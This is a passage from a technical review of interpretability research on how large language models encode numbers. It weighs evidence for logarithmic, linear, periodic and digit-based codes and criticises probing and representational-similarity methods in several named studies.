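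When hidden states lie on a curve, distance along the curve may measure their spacing better than straight-line distance. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that if similarity between nearby hidden states falls with the distance between the values they represent, distances along the curve are proportional to distances between the values. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) supports this with data from Llama 3.1 8B. For sequential concepts, distances along the curve of hidden states correlated strongly with distances along a matching curve of the model's output probabilities, while straight-line distances correlated less well. Still, later layers work on weighted sums of the hidden state, so the network could also use a straight direction.

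The direction of greatest variance may also be only weakly related to magnitude. In *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026) examined OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. For decimals between 0 and 1, a linear model recovered the raw value with an R² of 0.96 or higher, but the first principal component had an R² as low as 0.04 for Google's model and explained at most 29% of the variance for any provider. When the numbers included negative integers, the first component mainly encoded the sign.

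The case for the PCA index would be stronger if the index predicted something outside the projection. *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, by Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, reports two such relations in nine models. The index was higher in models whose training text contained relatively more large integers, and models with a higher index were better at picking the larger of two numbers. This suggests that the index reflects a real difference between models. But nine models trained on four collections of text may differ in many other ways, and both relations could hold without logarithmic spacing.

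### The target in "linear" probing

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui trained probes on LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B with 9,000 addition problems, 1,000 for each length from 2 to 10 digits. The probes' target was always log₂(x), so "linearly" means only that a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries gives the logarithm of the number. Later papers nevertheless often cite the study as the main evidence against a logarithmic code.

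They argued for linearity by comparing two kinds of probe. A small neural network with 256 hidden units, which could have learned a curved relation, predicted the logarithms no better than the linear probe. They did not compare log₂(x) with x as targets, so the result favours neither a linear nor a logarithmic scale.

Cacioli nevertheless describes the study as finding that linear targets predict better than logarithmic ones, and tries to reconcile it with AlQuabeh and colleagues' findings. AlQuabeh and colleagues cite the study for the assumption that models space numbers uniformly. The two sets of findings conflict much less than these descriptions suggest, because AlQuabeh and colleagues found a direction along which numbers look roughly logarithmic, and the study they cite found that a weighted sum can recover the logarithm.

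Zhu and colleagues report very high R² values in every layer, yet their probes came within 1% of the correct number less than half the time. They suggest that the models may use a stronger non-linear encoding or may encode numbers imprecisely. The wide range of the numbers is enough to allow a high R² alongside such low accuracy. The base-2 logarithms of the numbers have a standard deviation of about 8.6, so an R² of 0.999 still allows a typical error of 0.27, or 21% of the number. A probe that detected only the number of digits would reach an R² of about 0.99. Zhu and colleagues checked that their probes detected more than the number of digits by training other probes to predict a random number of the same length as the one in the problem, and those probes did worse.

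### Probes that compare better than the model answers

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner also probed for log-magnitude. They tested seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. In Mistral-7B, one probe recovered the log-magnitudes of numbers in both notations with an R² above 0.998 and a median error of about 2.3%. On numerals in scientific papers, the R² was 0.51 and the median error was 19%.

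The near-perfect fit depended on training with both notations. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and a probe trained only on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. A probe that had found a scale common to both notations should have worked on both. Yuchi and colleagues explain that training on one notation leaves the probe underdetermined, so many directions fit equally well and most do not transfer. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with a different kind of probe in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*. Probes trained on artificial arithmetic text did poorly on natural language, while probes trained on natural language worked on both.

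Yuchi and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict which number was larger, using the hidden state at the end of the question. The classifiers were correct for 93.5% to 98.9% of pairs, depending on the model. When the models answered the same questions in words, after one worked example, they were correct only 50% to 70% of the time.

Part of this gap reflects how the models handled the example. LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always named the second number, which was the answer in the example. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the order in the example, LLaMA-2-7B always named the first. All the models answered better with more examples, and they made no errors on pairs in the same notation.

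When two numbers were within about 15% of each other, comparing the logarithms predicted by the log-magnitude probes was no better than guessing. The classifiers were much more robust for close pairs in four of the seven models. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that these four models compare the numbers internally, but it is still unclear whether they use logarithms to do so. Fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of the models' answers from 57% to 92%, and adding the classifier's error to the training objective raised it to 95%. Adding the log-magnitude probe's error did not improve accuracy, perhaps because that probe was already very accurate.

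### Reading n and log n from the same hidden states

A probe trained on fewer examples than dimensions is almost guaranteed to succeed, so a successful probe for log n does not show that n is any harder to read. Cacioli trained a probe for log n on 26 numbers, with 4,096 entries in each hidden state, and its R² was 1.0 in every layer. The probe had 4,097 adjustable values to satisfy 26 equations. Unless some of the hidden states are exact combinations of others, such a probe can fit log n, n, or 26 random numbers perfectly. Cacioli acknowledges the problem and therefore checked separately that the first principal component followed log n.

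Testing on new examples removes this trivial success, but probes can often still recover the raw value. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) describes probes for raw values in number sequences, trained on 4,500 examples and tested on 500 others, with shuffled labels as a control. The probes could recover the difference between successive numbers throughout the model, but they recovered the last number in the sequence less well in later layers. Yuchi and colleagues' probes recovered log-magnitudes from the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

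Linear probes can read both n and log n from the same model because a weighted sum can build one curve out of others. Suppose a model stores log n along one direction, and its hidden states curve so that other directions follow the square and cube of log n. For numbers spread evenly over a very wide range, log n alone predicts n with an R² of 0.75. Adding the square raises this to 0.94, and adding the cube raises it to 0.98. A linear probe for n would therefore do well even though no single direction was built to store n. Similarly, a probe for log n can do well on a model that stores n along one direction and whose hidden states curve into others.

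### Errors, targets and the choice of numbers

Comparing R² for probes trained on n and log n doesn't establish whether a model encodes numbers linearly or logarithmically, because the two targets weight errors differently. Suppose a probe predicts 1,100 for 1,000 and 50 for 1. The raw errors are 100 and 49, so after squaring, the error on 1,000 counts about four times as much. In base-10 logarithms the errors are 0.04 and 1.70, so the error on 1 counts about 1,700 times as much. A probe trained on n will therefore fit large numbers slightly better even if that means large proportional errors on small ones, and a probe trained on log n will do the reverse.

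The choice of test numbers also changes the score, as it did in children's studies that tested mostly low numbers. Suppose a probe's estimates of numbers from 1 to 1,000 scatter by 20% of each number's value. One researcher draws the test numbers evenly from the whole range, while another draws them log-uniformly, so that a third fall between 1 and 10, a third between 10 and 100, and the rest above 100. The table gives approximate R² values for both samples.

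| Scored on | Even sampling | Log-uniform sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| log n | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The hidden states and the probe's precision are the same in all four cells. Zhu and colleagues used equal numbers of problems for each digit length, which is close to log-uniform sampling, and scored their probes on log n. That combination has the highest value in the table. Someone who compared their R² with that of a raw-value probe tested on evenly spread numbers could mistake a difference in scoring method for a difference in format.

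One remedy is to train probes on different targets and score them all on the same scale. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, using the vectors that models assign to the tokens 0 to 999 before the first layer. They fitted a linear probe, a logarithmic probe whose output they converted back to the original scale, and probes built from sine waves and from binary digits. They scored each probe by how often it gave the exact integer. The sine-wave probe consistently did best and was almost perfect for most models.

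Exact-match scoring has its own bias because it treats a reading of 998 for 999 as a complete failure, so a probe with an error of 0.1% can fail on the largest numbers. The result shows that the vectors identify each integer precisely, which neither the linear nor the logarithmic probe had revealed. It doesn't rule out a direction that also gives a number's approximate size, on either scale.

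## Distance comparisons and the curves left out of them

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares distances between whole hidden states, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a projection. Cacioli used it to test whether language models store magnitude logarithmically or linearly, and the logarithmic model fit better in every comparison he ran. He did not test periodic codes, though other researchers have strong evidence for them.

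### From hidden states to a rank correlation

The researcher measures the distance between every pair of hidden states for 26 numbers at one layer, which gives 26 × 25 / 2 = 325 distances. Cacioli used both the straight-line (Euclidean) distance and the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. The researcher then calculates the distances that each candidate code predicts for the same pairs. A linear code predicts a distance of |a − b| between a and b, and a logarithmic code predicts |log a − log b|.

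Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the measured and predicted distances agree. It ranks each set from shortest to longest and correlates the ranks. The candidate codes predict different orders. In a linear code, 500 and 1,000 are much further apart than 1 and 10 (500 against 9), while in a logarithmic code they are closer together (0.69 against 2.30). Because only the order counts, it doesn't matter if the measured distances level off for numbers that are very far apart.

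The 325 distances are not independent, because each number belongs to 25 pairs. One oddly placed hidden state shifts 25 distances, and an ordinary significance test would treat these as 25 separate pieces of evidence. The Mantel test instead reassigns the 26 number labels at random, so that all of a number's distances move together, and recomputes the correlation. Cacioli repeated this 10,000 times per layer. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the real one. A low p-value shows that chance alone would rarely produce so high a correlation, which is a weak requirement here because almost any code that keeps numbers in order will put 1 closer to 2 than to 1,000.

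### Ninety-six wins for the logarithm

Cacioli publicly registered his hypotheses and criteria before collecting data. His main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and he specified that only the upper 16 of each model's 32 layers would count. The 26 numbers were the integers from 1 to 10, then 15, the tens from 20 to 100, and 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. He also tested 19 durations, from one second to one year, and 14 distances, from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. Two models, three kinds of magnitude and 16 layers make 96 combinations.

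The logarithm fit better than the straight line in all 96, by both rank correlation and AIC, whichever way he measured distance. For numbers in Llama's best layers, the logarithm had an R² of 0.83 to 0.88, compared with 0.14 to 0.32 for the line. Its rank correlations were 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for the line. The version of Llama without instruction tuning gave the same result. So did Qwen-2.5-7B, from a third model family he added later, although the logarithm's R² in Qwen's middle layers reached only 0.54.

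The count of 96 overstates the evidence somewhat. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so neighbouring layers share most of their content, and the result is closer to six findings than to 96. The AIC scores also treat the 325 distances as independent, although they come from only 26 numbers. For R² values of 0.85 and 0.25, the logarithm leads by about 520 if all 325 distances are counted and by about 42 if only the 26 numbers are, which is still a comfortable lead.

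The results for durations and distances are weaker. A year has 31.5 million seconds, so on a linear scale one second and one day are only 0.3% of the range apart. A linear code would put nearly all the durations in the same place, and almost any other code would fit better. Cacioli also wrote the durations in mixed units, such as "5 minutes" and "2 hours", and found that the models' hidden states were more similar for different durations in the same unit than for equal durations in different units. Since a minute is 60 seconds and an hour is 60 minutes, a model that grouped phrases by their unit could produce distances that look logarithmic without storing any durations. His registered plan called for switching to a single unit if this happened, but he did not run that version.

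### Digits and nouns

Cacioli checked whether the number of digits could explain the distances between numbers. Log magnitude explained 55% to 63% of the variation that remained after controlling for digit count, while digit count explained 8% to 15% of what remained after controlling for log magnitude. He concluded that digit count has a real effect, but one smaller than that of log magnitude.

How much digit count matters relative to the logarithm depends on the range of numbers tested. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, tested narrower ranges in six models and added a candidate that combines a logarithm with a fixed extra distance between numbers with different digit counts. This candidate fit better than the plain logarithm at every layer counted in the analysis, in every model. For numbers from 70 to 130, it raised Llama's best rank correlation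 from 0.44 to 0.68 and Mistral's from 0.14 to 0.32. The plain logarithm had ordered the distances rather poorly over this short range, which couldn't be seen in a sample running from 1 to 1,000.

To rule out word frequency, Cacioli matched 26 nouns to the numbers by the probability the model gives each word. The distances between the nouns followed their meanings (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.66) but hardly followed their frequency (0.04 to 0.17). Frequency alone evidently doesn't arrange just any set of words on a scale. It could still matter more among numerals, which appear in similar sentences and differ in little besides magnitude, spelling and frequency.

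### Comparisons and patching

The models behaved differently from one another despite their log-like distances. Cacioli asked them which of two expressions was larger, for example "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Llama was right on 78.5% of these questions and Mistral on 74.8%. Llama's accuracy rose with the ratio between the two numbers, from 75.2% at a ratio of 1.05 to 89.2% at a ratio of 3. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's accuracy tracked the difference between the numbers more closely than their ratio. Qwen scored 83.9% and its accuracy tracked the ratio, but the interval for its Weber fraction was so wide (0.04 to 1.53) that the estimate is not very informative.

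Mistral scored only 50% on plain digits such as 47 and 83 because it kept choosing the same position. The wording of the prompt is a more likely cause than the one Cacioli infers, that the model has a magnitude scale but no working way to read answers from it. He reports much higher accuracies on digits elsewhere, with 97.6% and 99.4% for the two main models in preparing a later test, and at least 99.9% for Mistral in the study of digit boundaries.

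Both main models scored at chance on durations and distances (47% to 50%). Cacioli takes this as evidence that logarithmic geometry isn't enough for competent comparison. He acknowledges that the mixed units could also explain the scores, since comparing "1 year" with "200 days" requires converting units.

Cacioli also measured what he calls precision, which is one divided by the distance between neighbouring test numbers. He predicted that it would fall as the numbers grew, and it did in Llama but not in Mistral. This is weak evidence about format. Consecutive integers get closer together on a logarithmic scale, so precision should rise. His test numbers were also unevenly spaced, which would make it go up and down.

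The scatter of the hidden states is more informative. In *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, Cacioli (2026) compared each number's hidden states across five sentences. In Llama, the scatter along the leading direction shrank as the number n grew, roughly as n^−0.19. To the extent that variation across sentences can stand in for noise, this counts against a linear code with scalar variability. It also means that logarithmic spacing would not give these models Weber's law exactly, because 100 and 120 would be about one and a half times as easy to separate as 10 and 12.

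Patching tests whether a model uses a direction in its hidden states. Cacioli shifted the hidden state during a comparison along the direction his probe associated with log n, and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. He did the same with ten random directions. The registered version used digits, which the models compared almost perfectly, so patching could show little. He then repeated the test with expressions like "three dozen".

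| Model | Layer | Change in probability | Ratio to random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 5 (early) | 0.028 | 4.1 |
| Llama | 23 (clearest geometry) | 0.001 | 1.2 |
| Mistral | 13 (early) | 0.011 | 2.9 |
| Mistral | 22 (clearest geometry) | 0.001 | 2.3 |

For Llama's layer 23, Cacioli's table of results gives a change of 0.001, but his discussion gives 0.011, against 0.009 for random directions. The discussion probably dropped a zero from both figures, since 0.0011 and 0.0009 also give the reported ratio of 1.22 and round to the figure in the table. The study of digit boundaries offers some support for this. The effect of random directions in the same model fell from 0.009 at layer 5 to 0.002 at layer 23 in that study, while the discussion's figures would have it rise from 0.007 to 0.009. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the study patched a different direction and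 measured confidence instead of probability. If 0.011 were correct, Llama's late layer would have moved answers as much as Mistral's early layer, whose effect Cacioli counts as real.

He concludes that the models use magnitude in the early layers and that the late layers, where the geometry is clearest, are not involved in the comparison. The ratios support this for Llama. For Mistral, the drop from 2.9 to 2.3 is small, and most of the decline in the raw effect must come from something that also weakens random patches. A patch along one direction would also fail to detect a late layer that uses magnitude in a more complicated way.

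### What three candidate curves could distinguish

Cacioli compared a straight line, a logarithm and a power curve. Mild compressions are an exception to his concession that any smooth compression would have scored similarly. The table shows how well a line and a logarithm would fit the 325 distances if the model's encoding were exactly the one in the left column.

| Actual code | R² of the line | R² of the logarithm |
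| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Square root | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Fourth root | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Logarithmic | 0.35 | 1.00 |

If the code were a square root of n, a line would have fit better than a logarithm. The logarithm fit better, which rules out mild compression, at least if the code is a power of n. Llama's R² for the line, 0.14 to 0.32, is also far below what a fourth root would give, so strong compression is well supported. The comparisons still don't rule out other curves that bend about as much as a logarithm.

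The power curve's exponent should have measured how strong the compression was, but it came out at about 0.01 in Llama, Mistral and Qwen alike. Three models with different training data and different quality of fit are unlikely to agree so closely by chance. A search for the best exponent needs a lower limit above zero, because n to the power 0 is 1 for every n, which makes every predicted distance zero. Cacioli does not state his limit. If it was 0.01, the search stopped there, and the result means that the distances were at least as compressed as a logarithm.

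Negative exponents would then be worth trying. With an exponent of −0.5, the steps from 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 are 0.68, 0.22 and 0.07, so large numbers bunch together near an upper limit. AlQuabeh and colleagues found this kind of compression in three of their six models, where the scaling rate index was below 1. Until someone extends the search, Cacioli's claim that the models compress number more than any human sense compresses its stimulus depends on a value that may only be a setting in his software.

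At an exponent of 0.01, the AIC scores of the power curve and the logarithm differ by little more than 2, the penalty for the power curve's extra parameter. For durations, the power curve did better than the logarithm in 9 of Llama's 16 layers and 4 of Mistral's.

Cacioli left out curves made of straight segments because efficient coding, the theory he was testing, gives no reason to expect them. That makes them unlikely under the theory, but a fit comparison is supposed to test the theory against alternatives it doesn't predict. Two straight segments had already fit many children's number-line estimates better than a logarithm.

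### The test for periodic codes that never ran

Cacioli knew of the evidence for periodic codes and registered a test for them. He would search for periodic structure in what the three curves left unexplained, but only if their R² fell below 0.20 in most layers for at least one combination of model and kind of magnitude. This never happened, so he didn't run the search, but he still reports finding no evidence of leftover periodic encoding.

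Under this rule, a logarithmic trend can escape comparison with a periodic pattern, the alternative it most needs to be tested against. A trend that explained 21% of the variation would have blocked the search even if the other 79% were perfectly periodic. The logarithm left 12% to 17% unexplained in Llama's best layers and at least 46% in Qwen's middle layers. Cacioli gives the lowest R² across the 96 combinations as 0.68. That is also his lowest rank correlation, and *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* repeats the range from 0.68 to 0.96 as correlations, so he probably reported a correlation as R² by mistake. The lowest R² would then be below 0.68, though perhaps still above the trigger.

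His choice of numbers would have made a search difficult anyway. Sixteen of the 26 numbers are multiples of 10, and 15 is the only number above 10 that isn't. A code that repeats every 2, 5 or 10 numbers represents all multiples of 10 identically, so it would add no distance between the two numbers in 120 of the 325 pairs.

The choice of numbers even slightly favours the logarithm. Suppose a model stored only a number's last digit, as a point on a circle, and nothing about its size. The numbers from 1 to 9 would spread around the circle, while the 16 multiples of 10 would share one point, which looks like compression. The distances between these points would have an ordinary correlation of 0.28 with logarithmic distances and −0.16 with linear ones, so the logarithm would fit better than the line even though the model stored no magnitudes. A correlation of 0.28 is far too low for last digits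 to be the main source of Cacioli's results, but with these numbers, the logarithm can beat the line more easily than it seems.

### Sinusoidal number representations

A periodic code with period T stores a number n as the pair cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), which is a point on a circle. The point returns to its start every T numbers, so with T = 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a point. Identifying a number therefore takes several circles with different periods, just as the hands of a clock together give the time. Researchers look for such codes with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves and measures the strength of each. Periodic structure appears as spikes at particular periods.

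Kadlčík and colleagues found that a periodic probe identified exact integers more accurately than a logarithmic one. The periodic probe compared a projection of each number's vector with sine and cosine waves, then chose the integer that matched best. Because a model has only one vector for each number token, such as 42, the probes had to identify integers they had not seen in training. The researchers split the numbers into 20 parts and tested probes on each part after training them on the other 19. The probes scored zero on random vectors and on shuffled numbers.

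The comparison was uneven, because the logarithmic probe reads a single direction, while the periodic probe is a classifier that uses 100 learned features. But the periodic probe also outperformed the binary-digit probe, which was a classifier of the same design, so its advantage over binary digits doesn't come from flexibility alone.

The periodic probe did poorly on one model, OLMo 2 32B, whose number vectors show little wave-like regularity. The model still got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so it either adds accurately without a periodic code or forms one in later layers. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread the tokens 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the vectors for those tokens to fit the pattern of the rest, and the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, which suggests that the model makes some use of the pattern.

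Štefánik and colleagues looked beyond the input vectors. They designed a probe in which each feature is a single sine wave with its own frequency, height and starting point, and trained it at every layer of six models on numbers in recipes, medical codes and other ordinary text. It recovered integers it had not seen in training with over 90% accuracy in most cases, and the weak results came mainly from the first and last layers. Probes trained on one middle layer of Llama 1B also worked on the other middle layers. Pushing hidden states towards the probe's pattern for the right answer corrected up to 30% of the models' multiplication errors and up to 42% of their division errors.

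Štefánik and colleagues also used RSA, but to compare eight models with each other rather than with a theoretical code. The distances between number vectors agreed more closely across models than the distances between random word fragments did. The models therefore share a geometry, though this comparison doesn't identify which one. All eight also had the same 63 strongest frequencies for numbers, but the researchers had picked 63 because it was the largest count that gave perfect agreement.

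They conclude from the probe's accuracy that sinusoidal representation is the dominant scheme in language models. The evidence for periodic structure is strong, but a probe made of sine waves can also read magnitude. A wave that takes 2,000 numbers to complete a cycle only rises or only falls over much of the range from 0 to 999, and their probe could learn waves of any length. The sum of several slow waves can closely approximate a logarithm. High accuracy therefore shows that the waves fit, but not that the hidden states contain only short cycles.

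Spikes in a Fourier transform also need careful interpretation. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, and also in a plain count of how often each number appears in text. They then trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could recover a number's last digit from its vector. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 on a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It did no better than guessing on an LSTM, an older kind of network, even though the LSTM had a larger periodic signal than the transformer.

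A spike at period 10 measures how far apart the average vectors for the ten last digits are. If the vectors for numbers with the same last digit are scattered more widely than those averages differ, the ten groups overlap and no linear probe can separate them. Fu and colleagues prove that a periodic signal is necessary for such a probe to work but not sufficient, however strong the signal is. Concluding from the spike that the model has a usable periodic code is the same mistake as concluding from a good logarithmic fit that the model stores logarithms.

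### A scale and a circle in the same vector

A hidden state with 4,096 entries has room for both codes. Suppose a model stores ln n along one direction and the last digit on a circle of radius 0.5 in two others, all at right angles. Squared distances along perpendicular directions add up, so the squared distance between m and n is

(ln m − ln n)² + sin²(π(m − n)/10).

For 40 and 80, the second term is zero and the distance is ln 2, or 0.69. For 40 and 45, the logarithms differ by only 0.12, but the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, so the model gives a distance of 1.01, which is larger than the distance between 40 and 80.

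An RSA study that tested only multiples of 10 would find a perfect logarithm in this model. PCA on the numbers from 1 to 1,000 would find one too, because ln n has a variance of about 1 over that range and each direction of the circle has a variance of 0.125. A study of the numbers from 40 to 49 would find almost only the circle, and a probe for the exact integer would be much more accurate with the circle than without it. Each of these analyses could produce a good fit while describing only part of the code.

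Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a combination of this kind in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They described the hidden state for a number *a* between 0 and 99 as a weighted sum of *a* and the cosines and sines of 2π*a*/T, for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. With only one period, this sum traces a helix as *a* increases. In GPT-J, the periodic parts were mostly at right angles to each other.

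They then inserted the fitted version of a hidden state into a run on a different addition problem and measured how much the score of the original problem's answer rose. The real hidden state raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, and the circles without the linear term by 6.83, so the periodic part accounts for most of the effect on addition. The helix did worse than an equal number of principal components on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so the hidden states probably contain something else that these tasks need.

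The helix has a linear size term, whereas Cacioli's distances are logarithmic. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose a linear term because, after GPT-J's first layer, the first principal component was close to a straight line from 0 to 99. When they extended the range to 360, the component broke sharply at 100. None of the alternatives they compared with the helix (principal components, circles alone and a polynomial in a) replaced a with log a. Cacioli's candidates included a logarithm but no circles, so neither comparison shows which size term fits best once the periodic part is included.

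## Digit count, spelling and frequency as rivals to magnitude

Whichever size term fits best, a language model may have computed it from the digits. Decimal notation adds one digit for every factor of ten, so a number's digit count rises in whole steps with its logarithm. A number's spelling and its frequency in text also vary with its size, so they could also explain the fit.

### How much digit count explains

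Suppose a researcher picks test numbers evenly in log value over D powers of ten, so that x = log₁₀ n is uniform between 0 and D. A uniform variable on an interval of length L has a variance of L²/12, so the variance of x is D²/12. Numbers with the same digit count fill an interval of length 1, and their variance around its midpoint is 1/12. Digit count alone therefore explains

1 − (1/12)/(D²/12) = 1 − 1/D²

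of the variance in log₁₀ n.

The leading digit explains 96% of the variance in log magnitude that digit count leaves unexplained. Within one power of ten, the numbers that begin with d fill a stretch of the log scale of length w = log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is 0.30 for 1 and 0.05 for 9. Each stretch holds a share w of the numbers and has an internal variance of w²/12, so the unexplained variance falls from 1/12 to the sum of w³/12 over the nine digits, which is 0.0368/12.

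| Powers of ten | Digit count | Digit count and leading digit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 96.3% |
| 2 | 75% | 99.1% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 99.6% |
| 6 | 97.2% | 99.9% |

If a system registered only how many digits a number has, a logarithm fitted to its responses over three powers of ten would have an R² of 0.89, compared with 0.48 for a straight line. The fit also depends on which numbers are tested. Across all whole numbers from 1 to 999, digit count explains only about 64% of the variance in log n, because nine in ten of those numbers have three digits.

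Cacioli controlled for digit count and found that log magnitude explained much more of the distances between hidden states than digit count did, but he did not control for the leading digit. All of his 26 numbers except 15 and 150 are a single digit, alone or followed by zeros. Length and leading digit together almost determine the magnitude of such numbers, so his data can hardly distinguish a code made of those two features from log n.

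In the informal write-up *LLMs Counting Digits, Not Storing a Number Line*, Yadav (2026) points out that when integers are sampled uniformly from 1 to a million, their value, log value and rank all rise together, so a probe that depends only on order can't separate them. Yadav recommends sets with gaps. In the set 10, 11, 12, 900, 950, 1,000, for example, the ranks are evenly spaced but the logarithms form two tight clusters. Separating magnitude from digit count requires both pairs like 98 and 102, which are close in size but differ in length, and pairs like 102 and 980, which have the same length but are far apart in size.

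### Circular digit codes in base 10

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, first examined models' mistakes. They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000. Most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern on sums of 15 numbers. If the model added noisy magnitudes, it should mistake a total of 833 for 831 or 834 more often than for 823 or 633.

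Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to 999, so these errors, which are multiples of 10, can't come from writing out an answer digit by digit. But they don't rule out a magnitude code, because a model that encoded the last digit exactly and the overall size only roughly would also make them.

Errors in comparing two numbers are hard to explain with a noisy magnitude scale. Levy and Geva tested pairs that differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. Llama was wrong on 6% of pairs that differed in the units digit, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. On any noisy magnitude scale, pairs that differ in the hundreds should be the easiest. Either the model was comparing digits, or most of its errors had a cause unrelated to size, such as a preference for one position in the question.

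Levy and Geva then trained a circular probe for each digit place. The probe turns a hidden state into two coordinates, which should match the digit's position on a circle of b evenly spaced points, where b is the number base. The angle gives the digit. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200, counting a number as correct only if every digit was right. The table shows the accuracy averaged over layers from the third onwards.

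| Base | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Others from 3 to 14 | up to 0.08 | up to 0.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Mistral processes numbers one digit at a time, which might lead it to encode each digit separately. Llama doesn't, so its high accuracy in base 10 is more surprising. The results for base 5 suggest that the hidden states hold more than separate decimal digits, because most base-5 digits depend on several decimal digits.

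In base 2,000, the whole number is a single point on one circle. Levy and Geva take the probe's failure in this base as evidence that the models don't store the value directly with enough precision for arithmetic. The failure is only weak evidence that the models store no magnitude, because the probe must get the angle right to within 0.09 degrees, compared with 18 degrees for a decimal digit. A probe that could place 1,500 to within 1% would be off by up to 15 and would almost always miss the exact number.

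Digit circles also make a poor magnitude scale for a linear probe, because 9 is next to 0 on the circle. If hidden states held only one plain circle per decimal digit, a linear probe for n would have an R² of about 0.63 on both 0 to 99 and 0 to 999. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a direction in GPT-J along which position changes almost linearly with n from 0 to 99, so that model's hidden states must hold something besides such circles.

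To test whether Llama uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva rotated one of them by half a turn at layer 3 while the model processed a prompt such as "375 + 0 =". Rotating the tens circle should change the answer to 325. The model gave the exact intended answer 10% of the time for the tens and 15% for the hundreds and units, and about half of its answers were close, such as missing the intended digit by one. Shifting the hidden state along a linear value direction produced the intended answer less than 1% of the time. Llama evidently uses the circles to some extent, though Levy and Geva acknowledge that hidden states may contain other representations of the same number.

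### Similarity in size and in spelling

In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3.1, to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tried to predict the ratings from two distances. One was edit distance, the fewest digit insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one numeral into the other, which is 1 for 100 and 200.

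The other they call log-linear distance. Leaving aside a tiny constant that allows for zero, it is

1 − exp(−|ln x − ln y|),

which simplifies to 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. It is 0.5 for 100 and 200, and also for 10 and 20. Replacing it with the plain difference between the numbers lowered the R² of the combined prediction from 0.73 to 0.57. This favours ratios over differences, but a linear code with scalar variability also makes discrimination depend on ratios, so the fit does not single out a logarithmic code.

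Marjieh and colleagues repeated the ratings with each number inside int( ) or str( ), which programmers use to mark whole numbers and strings of characters. The table gives the average R² across the six models.

| Prompt | Both distances | Log-linear alone | Edit distance alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain numbers | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| int( ) | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| str( ) | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

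Context changed the mixture of size and spelling but removed neither. For plain numbers, the separate scores for the two distances add up to more than their combined score because the distances overlap. Numbers that share their leading digits, such as 412 and 417, are close in both size and spelling.

Digit count alone can't explain how well log-linear distance predicts the models' ratings. If the ratings depended only on the lengths of the two numerals, the R² would be at most about 0.37, because most of the pairs consist of two three-digit numbers. The average R² was 0.61, and GPT-4o's was 0.43. A model that also used the leading digits could exceed this limit, so the ratings don't show that a model compares magnitudes without using the digits.

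Marjieh and colleagues found both distances inside Llama-3.1-8b as well. They trained two linear probes on the hidden state at the end of the question, one for each distance. The log-linear probe's output correlated 0.92 with log-linear distance and 0.39 with edit distance. The edit-distance probe's output correlated 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with log-linear distance. They interpret the cross-correlations as a sign that the two representations are entangled, but some cross-correlation is inevitable when the two distances are correlated.

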